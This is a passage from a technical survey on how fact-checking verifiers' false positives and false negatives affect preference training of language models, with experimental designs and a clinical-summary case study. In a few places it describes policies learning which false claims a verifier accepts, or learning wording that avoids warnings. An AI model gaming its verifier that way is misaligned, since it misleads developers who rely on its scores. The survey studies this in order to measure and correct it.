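An explicit reward for refusing can produce the same symptoms. KnowRL, a 2025 method from Ren and colleagues, rewards a model for answering correctly, stating supported facts, and refusing when it is unsure. When Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with it, average accuracy on five sets of questions fell from 28.6% to 20.8%, and longer training increased refusals without improving accuracy. KnowRL checks facts against Wikipedia, so false negatives may have contributed, but the reward for refusing is a simpler explanation. The test gave no credit for refusals, so the lower accuracy doesn't mean that the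 model made more false claims.

### Checking rejected items again

If the verifier often rejects true claims, the developer can send only the rejected ones to a second verifier. The evidence for this remedy comes from mathematics, where a rule-based program compares the final answer with a known one. Such programs rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a correct one written in an unexpected form, such as 12/36 for 1/3. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct. They also report that TinyV, a small language model that rechecks the program's rejections, improved the trained policy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. The study did not report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers.

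Cai and colleagues got less from a cheaper version, which sent a random tenth of the rejections to TinyV. They also used the results to estimate the FNR and apply their forward correction. The table shows the average share of mathematics problems solved on the first attempt, over six benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Rule only | Language-model judge only | Rule and second check | Second check and correction |
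|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

On three of the four models, the second check alone did worse than the plain rule. Checking a tenth of the rejections leaves about nine tenths of the false negatives, and any wrong answer TinyV accepts is a new false positive. Using a language model to judge every answer did even worse.

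For factual claims, the value of a second check also depends on how many rejections are mistaken. Suppose it accepts 60% of the true claims that the invented verifier rejects and 10% of the false ones. The FNR falls from 0.15 to 0.06, the FPR rises from 0.20 to 0.28, and J rises only from 0.65 to 0.66. If 90% of the policy's claims are true, then for every 1,000 claims the second check recovers 81 true ones and admits eight false ones. If 60% are true, it recovers 54 true ones and admits 32 false ones.

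The second check also has to search differently from the first. Rereading the same pages will not find Marten's catalogue, so the developer should try new queries or another collection of documents. A second model that reads only the original evidence can correct mistakes in how that evidence was judged, but it cannot find documents the first search missed.

### Correcting the gradient with an estimated FNR

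In the mathematics experiments, adding the forward correction beat the plain rule on all four models. The correction weights each accepted response by the FNR and each rejected response by the FNR minus 1. With the invented verifier's error rates, these weights are 0.15 and −0.85. A correct response then has an average weight of 0.85 × 0.15 − 0.15 × 0.85 = 0, and a wrong one averages 0.20 × 0.15 − 0.80 × 0.85 = −0.65.

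The difference between these averages is J, or 0.65, the same as without the correction. The two weights are the ordinary rewards of 1 and 0 minus a constant, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting a constant does not change the average update in the simplest form of policy-gradient training. The benefit must therefore come from how the method behaves with small groups and GRPO's other adjustments. For example, if the program rejects all eight responses in a group, the model learns nothing from them under GRPO, whereas the forward correction lowers the probability of all eight.

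The correction also helped when the FNR depended on the format of the answer. In another mathematics test, the FNR was 0.05 for some formats and 0.45 for others. Training without a correction lowered accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9%. This result may not carry over to biographies, because a policy can give the same mathematical answer in another format but cannot turn a poorly documented fact into a well-documented one.

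The backward correction could in principle remove the incentive to drop rare facts, if the developer knows separate error rates for well-documented and rare claims. It replaces each verdict *v*, which is 1 or 0, with (*v* − FPR)/*J*. Suppose the FPR is 0.20 for both kinds of claim, and the FNR is 0.05 for well-documented claims and 0.45 for rare ones:

| Claim | If accepted | If rejected | Average for a true claim |
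|---|---|---|---|
| Well documented | 1.07 | −0.27 | 1 |
| Rare | 2.29 | −0.57 | 1 |

True claims of both kinds now get the same score on average, and false ones average 0. Individual scores for rare claims are noisier, and the developer has to audit enough rare claims to estimate their error rates. None of the studies here tested this correction on factual claims. The correction cannot help if the search finds no evidence for any rare claim, because the verifier then rejects true and false claims alike and J is 0.

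### Choosing the acceptance threshold

A verifier that reports its confidence in each claim lets the developer choose how much confidence to require. A higher threshold lowers the FPR and raises the FNR. The best setting depends on the cost *C_F* of a false claim that the policy learns and the cost *C_T* of a true claim that it loses. If the verifier's confidence is a reliable probability *p* that the claim is true, accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C_F* and rejecting it has one of *p* × *C_T*. The developer should therefore accept a claim when:

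$$p>\frac{C_F}{C_F+C_T}$$

A developer who would give up four true claims to avoid one false claim can set *C_F* to 4 and *C_T* to 1, which gives a threshold of 80%. But language models' confidence scores are often unreliable, so it is safer to audit a few thresholds and compare their total costs. Suppose the invented verifier has the error rates below at three settings. The costs are for 1,000 claims and assume that the policy learns every false claim the verifier accepts and loses every true claim it rejects.

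| Setting | FPR | FNR | J | Cost if 90% of claims are true | Cost if 60% are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 347 | 338 |
| Usual | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 215 | 410 |
| Lenient | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 205 | 670 |

When 90% of claims are true, for example, the usual setting accepts 20 false claims and rejects 135 true ones. Counting each accepted false claim four times as heavily as a rejected true one gives a weighted error of 4 × 20 + 135 = 215. The lenient setting has a slightly lower weighted error, and the strict setting has the lowest when only 60% of claims are true. The usual setting never has the lowest at this weight, even though it has the highest J, because J measures the strength of the training signal and doesn't depend on the weights or the share of claims that are true. With a weight of ten instead of four, the usual setting has the lowest weighted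 error at 90%, and the strict setting still has the lowest at 60%.

These totals overstate the harm from scattered errors, which partly average out during training. Repeated errors matter more, such as a search that never finds Marten's catalogue or always finds her namesake's page. The developer should also reconsider the threshold as the policy improves, because one that suits an early policy may later reject many true claims while blocking very few false ones.

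The same penalties can determine whether to accept or reject claims when evidence is missing. In the *LLMPEDIA* example, where 80% of unsettled claims were assumed to be true, rejecting them all loses 244 true claims, for a total penalty of 244. Accepting them all lets in 61 false claims with a penalty of 4 each, which is also 244. Accepting is therefore better only if more than 80% of the unsettled claims are true. A developer can estimate that share by having people search more thoroughly for evidence on a random sample. At $7.50 per claim, checking 200 would cost $1,500. If 80% turned out to be true, the 95% interval would run from about 74% to 85%, which wouldn't show which rule is better, but a result of 60% or 95% would.

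## Measuring which errors reached the trained model

Suppose the invented verifier accepts 72% of the policy's claims before training and 80% afterwards. The policy may be making more true claims, may have learned which false claims the verifier accepts, or may have shifted to facts that are easier to look up. The acceptance rate can't distinguish between these explanations. To find out which errors reached the policy, a developer needs training runs that differ in only one respect and a check on the results that doesn't depend on the verifier.

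No published study appears to have injected both false positives and false negatives into a fact-checker before DPO. Rad and colleagues and *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* injected the two separately, but into checks of code and arithmetic during online training. Cho and colleagues flipped finished preference labels, which does not distinguish the two kinds of error. The study by Chaduvula and colleagues is closest in subject, but it compared training methods and did not vary its labeller's error rates. The best available experimental designs therefore come mostly from work on code and mathematics.

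### Injecting each kind of error

To measure the effects of false positives and false negatives separately, a researcher starts from gold labels and adds one type of verifier error at a time. In some runs the researcher marks a chosen share of the false claims as true, and in others a chosen share of the true claims as false. The prompts, responses and training settings stay the same.

*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) measured how verifier errors affected performance on reasoning tasks, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO three times per setting. The average score was 48.4 with clean verdicts. It fell to 48.2 and 47.8 when the verifier rejected 5% and 10% of correct answers, and to 47.6 and 46.8 when it accepted 5% and 10% of wrong ones. Expressed as a dose-response slope, which is the change in an outcome per unit of injected error, the score fell 0.6 points for a ten-point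 rise in the false-negative rate and 1.6 points for the same rise in the false-positive rate.

In a factuality experiment, the outcome could be the number of false claims per biography. Let *D* be the difference in that number between the run with an injected FPR of *r* and the clean run with the same random seed *s*. The slope of the best straight line through zero is:

$$b_s=\frac{\sum_r r\,D_{r,s}}{\sum_r r^2}$$

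If false positive rates (FPRs) of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40 add 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 false claims per biography, the slope is 0.77/0.21, or about 3.7, so each ten-percentage-point increase in FPR adds about 0.37 false claims. The researcher calculates a slope for each seed and estimates the uncertainty from their spread. With three or more rates, the researcher can also check whether a straight line fits the data.

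The slope provides a baseline for comparing a real verifier's errors with random ones. In this example, random errors at an FPR of 0.20 would add about 0.7 false claims. If training with a real verifier that has the same FPR adds two, its false positives are probably more harmful than random ones, perhaps because they repeat or because the policy can trigger them.

Equal false positive and false negative rates can produce different numbers of wrong verdicts and reversed pairs. For pairs like the earlier one, with 20 and 15 true claims out of 25, an FPR of 0.20 with no false negatives reverses about 0.2% of pairs, while an FNR of 0.20 with no false positives reverses about 3%. J is 0.80 in both cases, but each pair contains 35 true claims and 15 false ones, so the verifier has more chances to reject a true claim than to accept a false one. A researcher who compares the two slopes should therefore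 also report them per wrong verdict and per reversed pair.

### Why flipping finished pairs is not enough

Flipping preference labels takes less work than altering the fact-checker's verdicts, but a flipped label doesn't show which kind of error caused it. A false positive can make the biography with Ilse Marten's wrong birth year win, and a false negative can make the one that omits her catalogue of mosses win. Each error flips one pair, but the first trains the policy to invent details and the second trains it to leave them out.

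Random flips also don't match the invented verifier's errors, because they reverse close and clear pairs equally often, while the verifier reverses close pairs far more often than clear ones.

Working with individual verdicts lets the researcher decide which errors occur together. Plesner and colleagues compared several error patterns in their code experiments, flipping 10% of test results in each. Qwen3 8B's best validation reward was 0.854 when they flipped individual results independently. It was 0.893 when they flipped the same test for every response in a group, close to the 0.900 without noise. They ran each of these settings only twice, but the difference fits the earlier point that errors shared by all the responses partly cancel.

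Random pair-level flips are still useful as a comparison. If verdict errors reverse 8% of pairs, another run can reverse a random 8% instead. Since both runs reverse the same number of pairs, a consistent difference between them must come from which pairs were reversed.

### Swapping the verifier

Injected errors may not resemble those a real verifier makes, so a developer can also compare two real verifiers by having both label the same responses to the same prompts and training one policy on each set of labels. Gu and colleagues made an informal version of this comparison. They concluded that the verifier matters because their ordinary DPO run beat FactTune, which uses the same loss, but the two methods also differed in other ways.

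*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), the study of incomplete code tests mentioned earlier, compared two groups of runs that differed only in the tests used for reward. Both trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 250 problems, with the same five seeds and 400 steps. One group was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing about a hundred extra tests instead. The weaker original tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on 292 held-out problems was only 0.20 points lower. The one-sided 95% upper limit on that loss was 0.75 points, within the 1.5 points Zhang had set before training as the largest acceptable loss. Zhang also used the extra tests to score the held-out problems, which should favour the group trained on them, so the small gap is fairly convincing at this scale.

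Zhang also sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and measured how often the weak tests accepted a program that the extra tests rejected. This rate takes little compute to measure, and it predicted which problems would produce rewarded false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. For 9 of 11 recurring errors, the untrained model's accepted programs already contained the same wrong output at least as often as the trained model's, so training had mostly preserved existing mistakes. Someone who examined only the trained model could easily have concluded that training with the weak tests had introduced them.

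A stricter verifier can also make mistakes. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that the extra tests rejected and confirmed that 48% were wrong. Most of the others had failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits. When two fact-checkers disagree, the developer therefore needs gold labels for a sample of the disagreements. Even then, swapping verifiers changes both the error rates and the pattern of errors, so this can show which verifier trains the better policy but not why.

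### Pairs in random order

Some changes during training may have nothing to do with the labels. The developer can detect them by training another model on the same pairs, with the "chosen" response in each picked at random. The flip rate is then 50%, so the labels carry no information about truth. If factual accuracy rises as much as it does with the verifier's labels, the gain can't be attributed to the verifier.

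Results from online training show why this control is worth running. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about whether the training algorithm, leaked test questions or the model's strength explains the gains.

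A control model trained on random pairs can also score below the untrained model. In the F-DPO experiments, ordinary DPO lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 50.0% to 47.2%. If random pairs caused a similar drop, comparing only with the untrained model would understate what the verifier's labels contributed. Liu and colleagues used a random-pair control in their work on clinical summaries.

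### Judges that share the verifier's mistakes

The choice of judge can change the size of a measured gain a lot. Cho and colleagues' method beat ordinary DPO on 76.9% of the Vicuna questions when a reward model, their main judge, compared the answers, and on 61.3% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Both judges ranked the method first among those compared, but its margin above 50% was 26.9 points with the reward model and 11.3 with Claude.

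Using a second judge helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the training verifier and the evaluator both have an FPR of 0.20, and gold labels identify 300 false claims:

| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts (60 claims) | 36 | 24 |
| Verifier rejects (240 claims) | 24 | 216 |

The evaluator accepts 60% of the false claims that the verifier accepts and 10% of those that the verifier catches. If training removes the false claims that the verifier catches and leaves the others, the evaluator's FPR rises from 0.20 towards 0.60, although the evaluator has not changed. If the evaluator's errors were independent of the verifier's, its FPR would stay at 0.20.

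The two systems make some of the same errors because they use the same documents. If both find the page about Marten's namesake, both will accept 1902 as her birth year. Shared training is another cause. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider or family, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given too.

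Evaluators with different names can still make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, a cheaper kind of judge from another vendor. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges together provided only about as much information as two independent votes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) therefore recommends measuring shared errors on responses that the trained model can produce. The table above is one way to do that. An evaluator with a different model, document collection and method of extracting claims is a sensible starting point, but the developer still has to test it for shared errors.

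Human checkers can provide the gold labels if they don't know which model wrote each response. Liu and colleagues had two researchers compare 50 pairs of summaries from 20 patients, showing them the evidence but hiding the models' identities. They balanced the order of the two summaries and reversed it for the second researcher, then averaged the results within each patient before calculating intervals. In a factuality experiment, the checkers should also label individual claims, because an overall preference does not show whether the policy added a false claim or dropped a true one. Judge models may be particularly poor at noticing omissions. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), the strongest judge overall was the worst at detecting them, although the judges differed by only about ten points on 50 items.

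### Correcting the acceptance rate

If the developer knows the verifier's error rates on the trained policy's claims, the earlier formula for a response's expected score can be turned around. The share of claims that the verifier accepts, *M*, equals FPR + *J* × *T*, where *T* is the share that are true. Solving for *T* gives:

$$T=\frac{M-\mathrm{FPR}}{J}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, introduced in 1978 for screening tests. Lee and colleagues and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both apply it to language model judges. For the invented verifier, an acceptance rate of 0.72 corresponds to a true share of (0.72 − 0.20)/0.65 = 0.80, and a rate of 0.80 corresponds to 0.60/0.65, or about 0.92. The measured gain of eight points would therefore be a real gain of about 12.

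This result assumes that training left the error rates unchanged. The same acceptance rate of 0.80 could mean something quite different:

| Error rates on the trained policy's claims | J | True share implied by 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| FPR 0.20, FNR 0.15 (unchanged) | 0.65 | 92% |
| FPR 0.40, FNR 0.15 | 0.45 | 89% |
| FPR 0.60, FNR 0.15 | 0.25 | 80% |
| FPR 0.20, FNR 0.05 | 0.75 | 80% |

The gain in the third row is illusory because 80 of every 100 claims are still true and 20 false, but the verifier now accepts 12 of the false ones instead of 4. In the last row, the policy has switched to better-documented facts, so the verifier rejects fewer true claims, but the share of true claims is again unchanged. A ten-point fall in the FNR raises the share of accepted claims by as much as a forty-point rise in the FPR, because there are four times as many true claims as false ones.

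An audit of the old policy therefore cannot validate the new one. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* tested judges on flawed answers from GPT-4o, then tested them again after Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the flawed answers to 200 of the questions. The judges' ranking mostly held, but their accuracy changed.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models with the same error rates can make a comparison between them less accurate. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The correction divides by J, so when J is small, a modest mistake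 in the assumed error rates causes a large mistake in the result. J can also differ between a policy's answers before and after training, so Fiedler's advice to report the difference in J, with an interval, applies here too.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Even with a fresh audit, the error rates are only estimates. Lee and colleagues give this approximate variance for the corrected share:

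$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat T)\approx\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{M(1-M)}{n}+\frac{(1-T)^2\,\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{m_0}+\frac{T^2\,\mathrm{FNR}(1-\mathrm{FNR})}{m_1}\right]$$

Here *n* is the number of claims that the verifier scored, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of false and true claims in the audit. Suppose the verifier scores 5,000 claims and people label 300 of them, finding 23 false and 277 true. If the error rates are still 0.20 and 0.15, the corrected share is 92%, give or take 6.5 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the FNR, because most of the claims are true.

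The 300 labels alone give a better estimate. If they are a random sample, the estimated share of true claims is 92%, give or take three points. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbots. None of seven judges beat an equal number of human labels used directly there, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

Fiedler recommends PPI++, which combines both sources. It starts with the true share in the labelled sample and adjusts it using the difference between the verifier's acceptance rates on that sample and on all the claims. With the invented verifier, this would narrow the interval by about a tenth. In the biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at 14.9 points. The simple correction is most useful when the developer can't afford new labels and wants to know how much the error rates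 would have to change to erase a gain.

As in the first audit, a bootstrap over whole prompts accounts for claims that share documents, but it now also has to cover the uncertainty in the correction. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this by resampling whole scientific papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for the judge's error rates and reapplying the correction. For a fact-checker, those values should come from resampling the audited claims by prompt.

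### A full experiment

The cost of gold labels is the main obstacle to a factuality version of these experiments. Four biographies for each of 1,500 people, with 25 claims per biography, contain 150,000 claims. Labeling them at the price Niwa and colleagues paid would cost more than $1.1 million. Using invented people avoids most of this cost.

The researchers could write complete profiles of 2,000 fictional people and fine-tune a model on articles about them. Half would appear in 40 articles each and half in two, so the researchers would control how rare each person is. Any specific claim that contradicts a profile or goes beyond it is false, so a judge with the full profile can label claims without searching. Human reviewers should check a sample of these labels. The researchers would use 1,500 of the fictional people for preference training and keep 500, half of them rare, for testing.

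The starting policy writes four biographies of each training subject, which gives six possible pairs. Every arm of the experiment uses these same responses and the same list of extracted claims:

| Arm | Verdicts or labels | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Gold labels | The best result this training can achieve |
| False positives | FPR 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, FNR 0 | The slope for accepted false claims |
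| False negatives | FNR 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, FPR 0 | The slope for rejected true claims |
| Both | FPR 0.20, FNR 0.15 | Whether the two effects add up |
| Clustered | FPR 0.20 in one arm, FNR 0.20 in another | Whether errors that occur together do more harm |
| Flipped pairs | As many random flips as the "both" arm has reversed pairs | Whether it matters which pairs are reversed |
| Random order | A coin toss for each pair | What changes without any information |
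| Real verifier | Verdicts from a search of the articles | Whether real errors do more harm than random ones |

These 13 settings need 65 training runs, with five seeds for each setting. In the clustered arms, one random draw covers all of a person's claims on a topic such as education, as if the verifier had found a misleading page or missed a document. Each run drops ties and then trains on the same number of pairs, so no setting benefits from more data.

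The arms should share the same random draws. For each seed, the researchers draw one random number between 0 and 1 for every distinct claim. At an FPR of 0.10, the altered verifier accepts the false claims whose number is below 0.10, and at 0.20 it accepts those below 0.20. The higher rate includes all the errors of the lower one and adds more, so chance differences in which claims the verifier gets wrong do not make the slope less precise. The false negative arms work the same way. Cho and colleagues used a simpler version, training every method on the same corrupted data.

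For each test biography, the researchers count the true claims, false claims and words, and record whether the policy declined to answer. They report each outcome separately for common and rare subjects. If the policy has learned from false positives, false claims should increase. If it has learned from false negatives, true claims should fall and abstentions may rise, especially for rare subjects. If true and false claims fall in proportion to length, the policy may simply be writing less. Precision alone would not reveal much of this, because it doesn't measure how much a response contains.

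The researchers should choose the main outcome and the smallest difference that matters before training, as Zhang did. The unit of analysis is the seed rather than the biography, because thousands of test claims from one run still measure only one trained model. With five seeds, a 95% interval extends about 1.24 standard deviations of the paired differences on each side of their mean, so the design will miss small effects. Invented people also have no misleading namesakes on the real web, so the results may not carry over to real people. A smaller repeat with real people, using only the clean, random-order and real-verifier arms, would test this.

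### Tracing behaviour to particular pairs

When a trained policy has picked up a bad habit, data attribution methods can suggest which preference pairs taught it. Many of them rest on one approximation. A small training step of size η on pair *i* changes the loss on a test pair *v* by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla\ell_i\cdot\nabla\ell_v$$

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the DPO loss, the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest. If the test pair marks the bad behaviour as "chosen" and the product of the gradients is positive, training on pair *i* moved the policy towards that behaviour.

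*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) adapted one such method, LESS, to DPO to trace why a model had begun to comply with harmful requests. The researchers trained a small adapter on 5% of the preference data, then compared each training pair's gradient with those of 150 test pairs in which the harmful response was marked as preferred. A similar study of factuality could use test pairs of biographies that are identical except for one invented detail, much as the pairs used to train EAVer differed only in their verdicts.

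There is some evidence that the method finds mislabelled pairs. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) used small trusted sets to look for human labels that favoured long or flattering answers. Annotators who could not see the original labels examined the 100 most suspicious pairs and 100 random ones, and found significantly more wrong labels among the suspicious ones.

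Self-influence is a related score that can be computed without a trusted set. It measures how strongly a training example reduces its own loss. Mislabelled examples tend to score high because the rest of the data contradicts them, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) demonstrated with image classification. Self-influence should be better at finding scattered flipped labels than a verifier's repeated errors. If the verifier mislabels most pairs about a topic, those pairs support one another and the correct ones look like outliers.

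None of these studies traced a false claim back to a fact-checker's error, and a high score alone does not prove that a pair caused the claim. To test this, the developer can remove the suspicious pairs, retrain, and compare the result with a run that removes the same number of randomly chosen pairs about the same subjects. If the false claims become rarer only when the suspicious pairs are removed, those pairs were a cause. Gold labels on the removed pairs then show whether the verifier had mislabelled them.

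### What to report

Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 survey proposes a reporting protocol for online training with automatic verifiers. Most of it applies to preference training for factuality:

| Theme | What to report for a fact-checker |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Model, version and prompt, document collection and its date, method of claim extraction, and the evaluation judge separately |
| Error rates | FPR and FNR, or J, with intervals, on the policy's own claims before and after training; separate tests of each kind of error; attempts to fool the judge; share of unusable verdicts |
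| Training | Gold-label accuracy beside the verifier's score, final and best checkpoints, variation between seeds |
| Evaluation | More than one model family, a random-label control, questions newer than the training data, results by topic |
| Data | An audit of the gold labels, the released verdicts and the code |

The requirement for a second model family addresses a weakness in the evidence, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Studies of preference training also need to report details that the protocol omits, including the rule for building pairs, the estimated flip rate, the number of ties dropped, and the lengths of chosen and rejected responses. Fiedler would also want any study that reports a corrected acceptance rate to state whether both models shared one set of error rates. If studies published the responses and the verdict on each claim,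 other researchers could later apply a better evaluator without repeating the training.

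## A worked case: clinical summaries and a verifier whose warnings are mostly wrong

When a patient leaves hospital, a physician writes a discharge summary, which includes an account of what the staff found, what they did and how the patient responded. Language models can draft this account from the patient's notes. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization* (2025) found that such drafts needed less editing than physicians' own versions but contained more invented details. Liu and colleagues designed VERI-DPO to reduce these inventions. It trains the summarising model with DPO on pairs ranked by a verifier. Their verifier was much weaker than the hypothetical one in the earlier examples, but the trained model still made fewer unsupported claims, according to a second judge.

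### What the verifier catches and misses

The verifier learned from labels in *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), which covers 100 intensive-care patients. *VeriFact* splits two summaries of each patient's stay, one by a physician and one by a language model, into a total of about 13,000 statements. Three clinicians compared each statement with the patient's other notes and labelled it "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed".

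Liu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to assign the same three labels, and treated only "not supported" as a warning. When building pairs, they lowered the model's score for that label so that it would give fewer but more reliable warnings. About 8% of the claims about held-out patients were unsupported. At the strict setting, the verifier caught 18% of these (its recall), and 29% of its warnings were correct (its precision). For 1,000 claims, that works out as follows:

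| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 14 | 66 (false positives) | 80 |
| Other claims | 35 (false negatives) | 885 | 920 |

With an accepted claim counted as a positive, the FPR is 0.82, the FNR is about 0.04 and J is only 0.14. Accepting every claim would be correct about 92% of the time, while this verifier is correct about 90% of the time. The strict setting also made the model somewhat worse at telling supported claims from unsupported ones. Without that setting, the same model caught 28% of unsupported claims and 25% of its warnings were correct, for a J of 0.20. Another verifier, built on Llama 3.1 and tuned to warn more often, caught 41% and 22% of its warnings were correct, for a J of 0.28.

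Some of the 35 mistaken warnings may concern claims that clinicians dispute. At least one of the three clinicians chose "not supported" for 26% of the statements that Chung and colleagues collected, and the clinicians agreed only 31–34% of the time on those statements. Some drop in agreement is inevitable because this selection excludes every statement that all three considered supported. But if the figure is an average over pairs of clinicians, a two-to-one split scores 33%, which suggests that unanimous "not supported" labels were rare. When the clinicians split two to one, the majority decides the label, so a warning that agrees with the one dissenting clinician counts as a mistake.

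Small changes in how the evidence is presented can also change a verifier's verdict. Chung and colleagues give the example of a claim that a patient became confused after taking the sleeping pill Ambien instead of methadone. Their verifier found seven relevant statements in the notes, including two that listed an infection as the cause of the confusion. It answered "not supported" when the statements were sorted by relevance, but "supported" when they were sorted by time, with dates in place of relevance scores.

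Larger verifiers can also have low recall. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) compared GPT-5.4's verdicts on medical answers, which it based on retrieved documents, with clinicians' labels. Precision was 56–64% and recall was only 19–26%. These figures are probably for detecting false claims.

### Unsupported does not mean false

The labels show whether the patient's notes support a statement, and a statement can be true without that support. Dua, Wolff and colleagues extracted 33,522 facts from physicians' discharge summaries for 200 hospital admissions in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026). A language model judge found support in the earlier notes for only 18.8% of them, compared with 65.4% of the facts in summaries by Llama-3.3-70B. Physicians also draw on conversations, decisions made at discharge and records missing from the database,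 so many of their unsupported statements are probably correct.

This makes physicians' summaries risky as training examples. A model that imitates them learns to state things that are not in its input, much as the model in FLAME did when Lin and colleagues trained it on facts it did not know. Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) found this effect in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, where fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on clinicians' own discharge instructions raised the number of errors in a test set from 29 to 57. VERI-DPO avoids the problem because the model being trained writes both summaries in each pair.

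The current release of the dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), has two negative labels. "Not supported" includes claims that the notes contradict or only partly support, while "not addressed" is for claims that the notes never mention. The verifier could therefore fail to flag an invented operation if nothing in the notes bears on it, so it partly follows the lenient rule of accepting a claim unless the evidence contradicts it.

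### Building the pairs

Each prompt contains excerpts from one patient's notes in chronological order. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote eight candidate summaries per prompt. The verifier checked the claims in each summary against passages retrieved from the patient's record. Each summary's utility score combined these verdicts with credit for length and coverage.

In each pair, the chosen summary had to have the better score and few warnings, and the rejected one had to have at least one high-confidence warning. The two also had to contain similar numbers of checkable claims. Further filters removed summaries that were too short or repetitive, which left 1,513 pairs from the training patients.

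In a repeat of this procedure with another random seed, the chosen summaries had 0.41 warnings on average and the rejected ones 4.30. Although most warnings are wrong, this difference is informative. A claim with a warning has a 29% chance of being unsupported, while a claim without one has a chance of about 7%. Suppose both summaries have 18 claims. The expected numbers of unsupported claims are then:

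$$\text{chosen: } 0.41\times 0.29+17.59\times 0.07\approx 1.3$$

$$\text{rejected: } 4.30\times 0.29+13.70\times 0.07\approx 2.2$$

The rejected summary therefore has about 0.9 more unsupported claims on average, even though the verifier misses most of the unsupported claims in both. Individual pairs are much less reliable than this average. If errors are independent, the chosen summary has fewer unsupported claims in about 58% of pairs, the same number in 20% and more in 22%. Without the ties, the flip rate is about 27%, more than three times the 8% in the running example. By the earlier formula for random flips, the 1,513 pairs would be worth about 250 clean ones.

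This estimate assumes that the warnings are as precise on the policy's summaries as they were on the audited claims. It would be too optimistic if many warnings in a summary came from a single missed document.

A simpler use of the verifier provides a check on the calculation above. Liu and colleagues also had the untrained model write eight summaries for each test prompt and kept the one the verifier ranked highest. This lowered the average number of warnings from 1.98 to 0.69. By the same calculation, unsupported claims should have fallen by about 0.3. GPT-4o, judging separately, found a fall of about 0.4, from 2.14 to 1.76. The verifier was therefore useful for ranking summaries, even though a physician would judge most of its individual warnings to be mistaken.

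### Results on 20 held-out patients

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the pairs and tested it on 120 prompts from 20 patients whose records they had not used in training. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on the chosen summaries alone. In the table, "unsupported" is the share of claims labelled "not supported".

| Method | Unsupported, training verifier | Unsupported, GPT-4o | Supported claims per summary, GPT-4o | Characters |
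|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10.7% | 11.6% | 12.0 | 1,855 |
| Fine-tuning on chosen summaries | 10.1% | 10.0% | 12.8 | 1,865 |
| Best of eight, no training | 3.4% | 8.3% | 14.4 | 1,900 |
| VERI-DPO | 1.9% | 6.4% | 14.6 | 2,159 |

Fine-tuning on only the chosen summaries had little effect, so most of the gain depended on contrasting them with the rejected ones. VERI-DPO also outperformed choosing the best of eight summaries, even though it writes only one. Its summaries were longer than the untrained model's and contained more supported claims, so the improvement did not come from writing less.

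The fall in the warning rate to 1.9% cannot directly measure accuracy. With an FNR of 0.04, the verifier should give warnings on about 4% of claims even if every claim is supported, so its error rates on the trained model's claims must differ from those in the audit. The untrained model's warning rate of 10.7% does not fit the audit either, since it would imply that almost half of that model's claims were unsupported. One likely reason is that the audited claims came from physicians and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, while the tested claims came from the smaller model that Liu and colleagues trained. The trained model may also have learned to avoid wording that triggers mistaken warnings.

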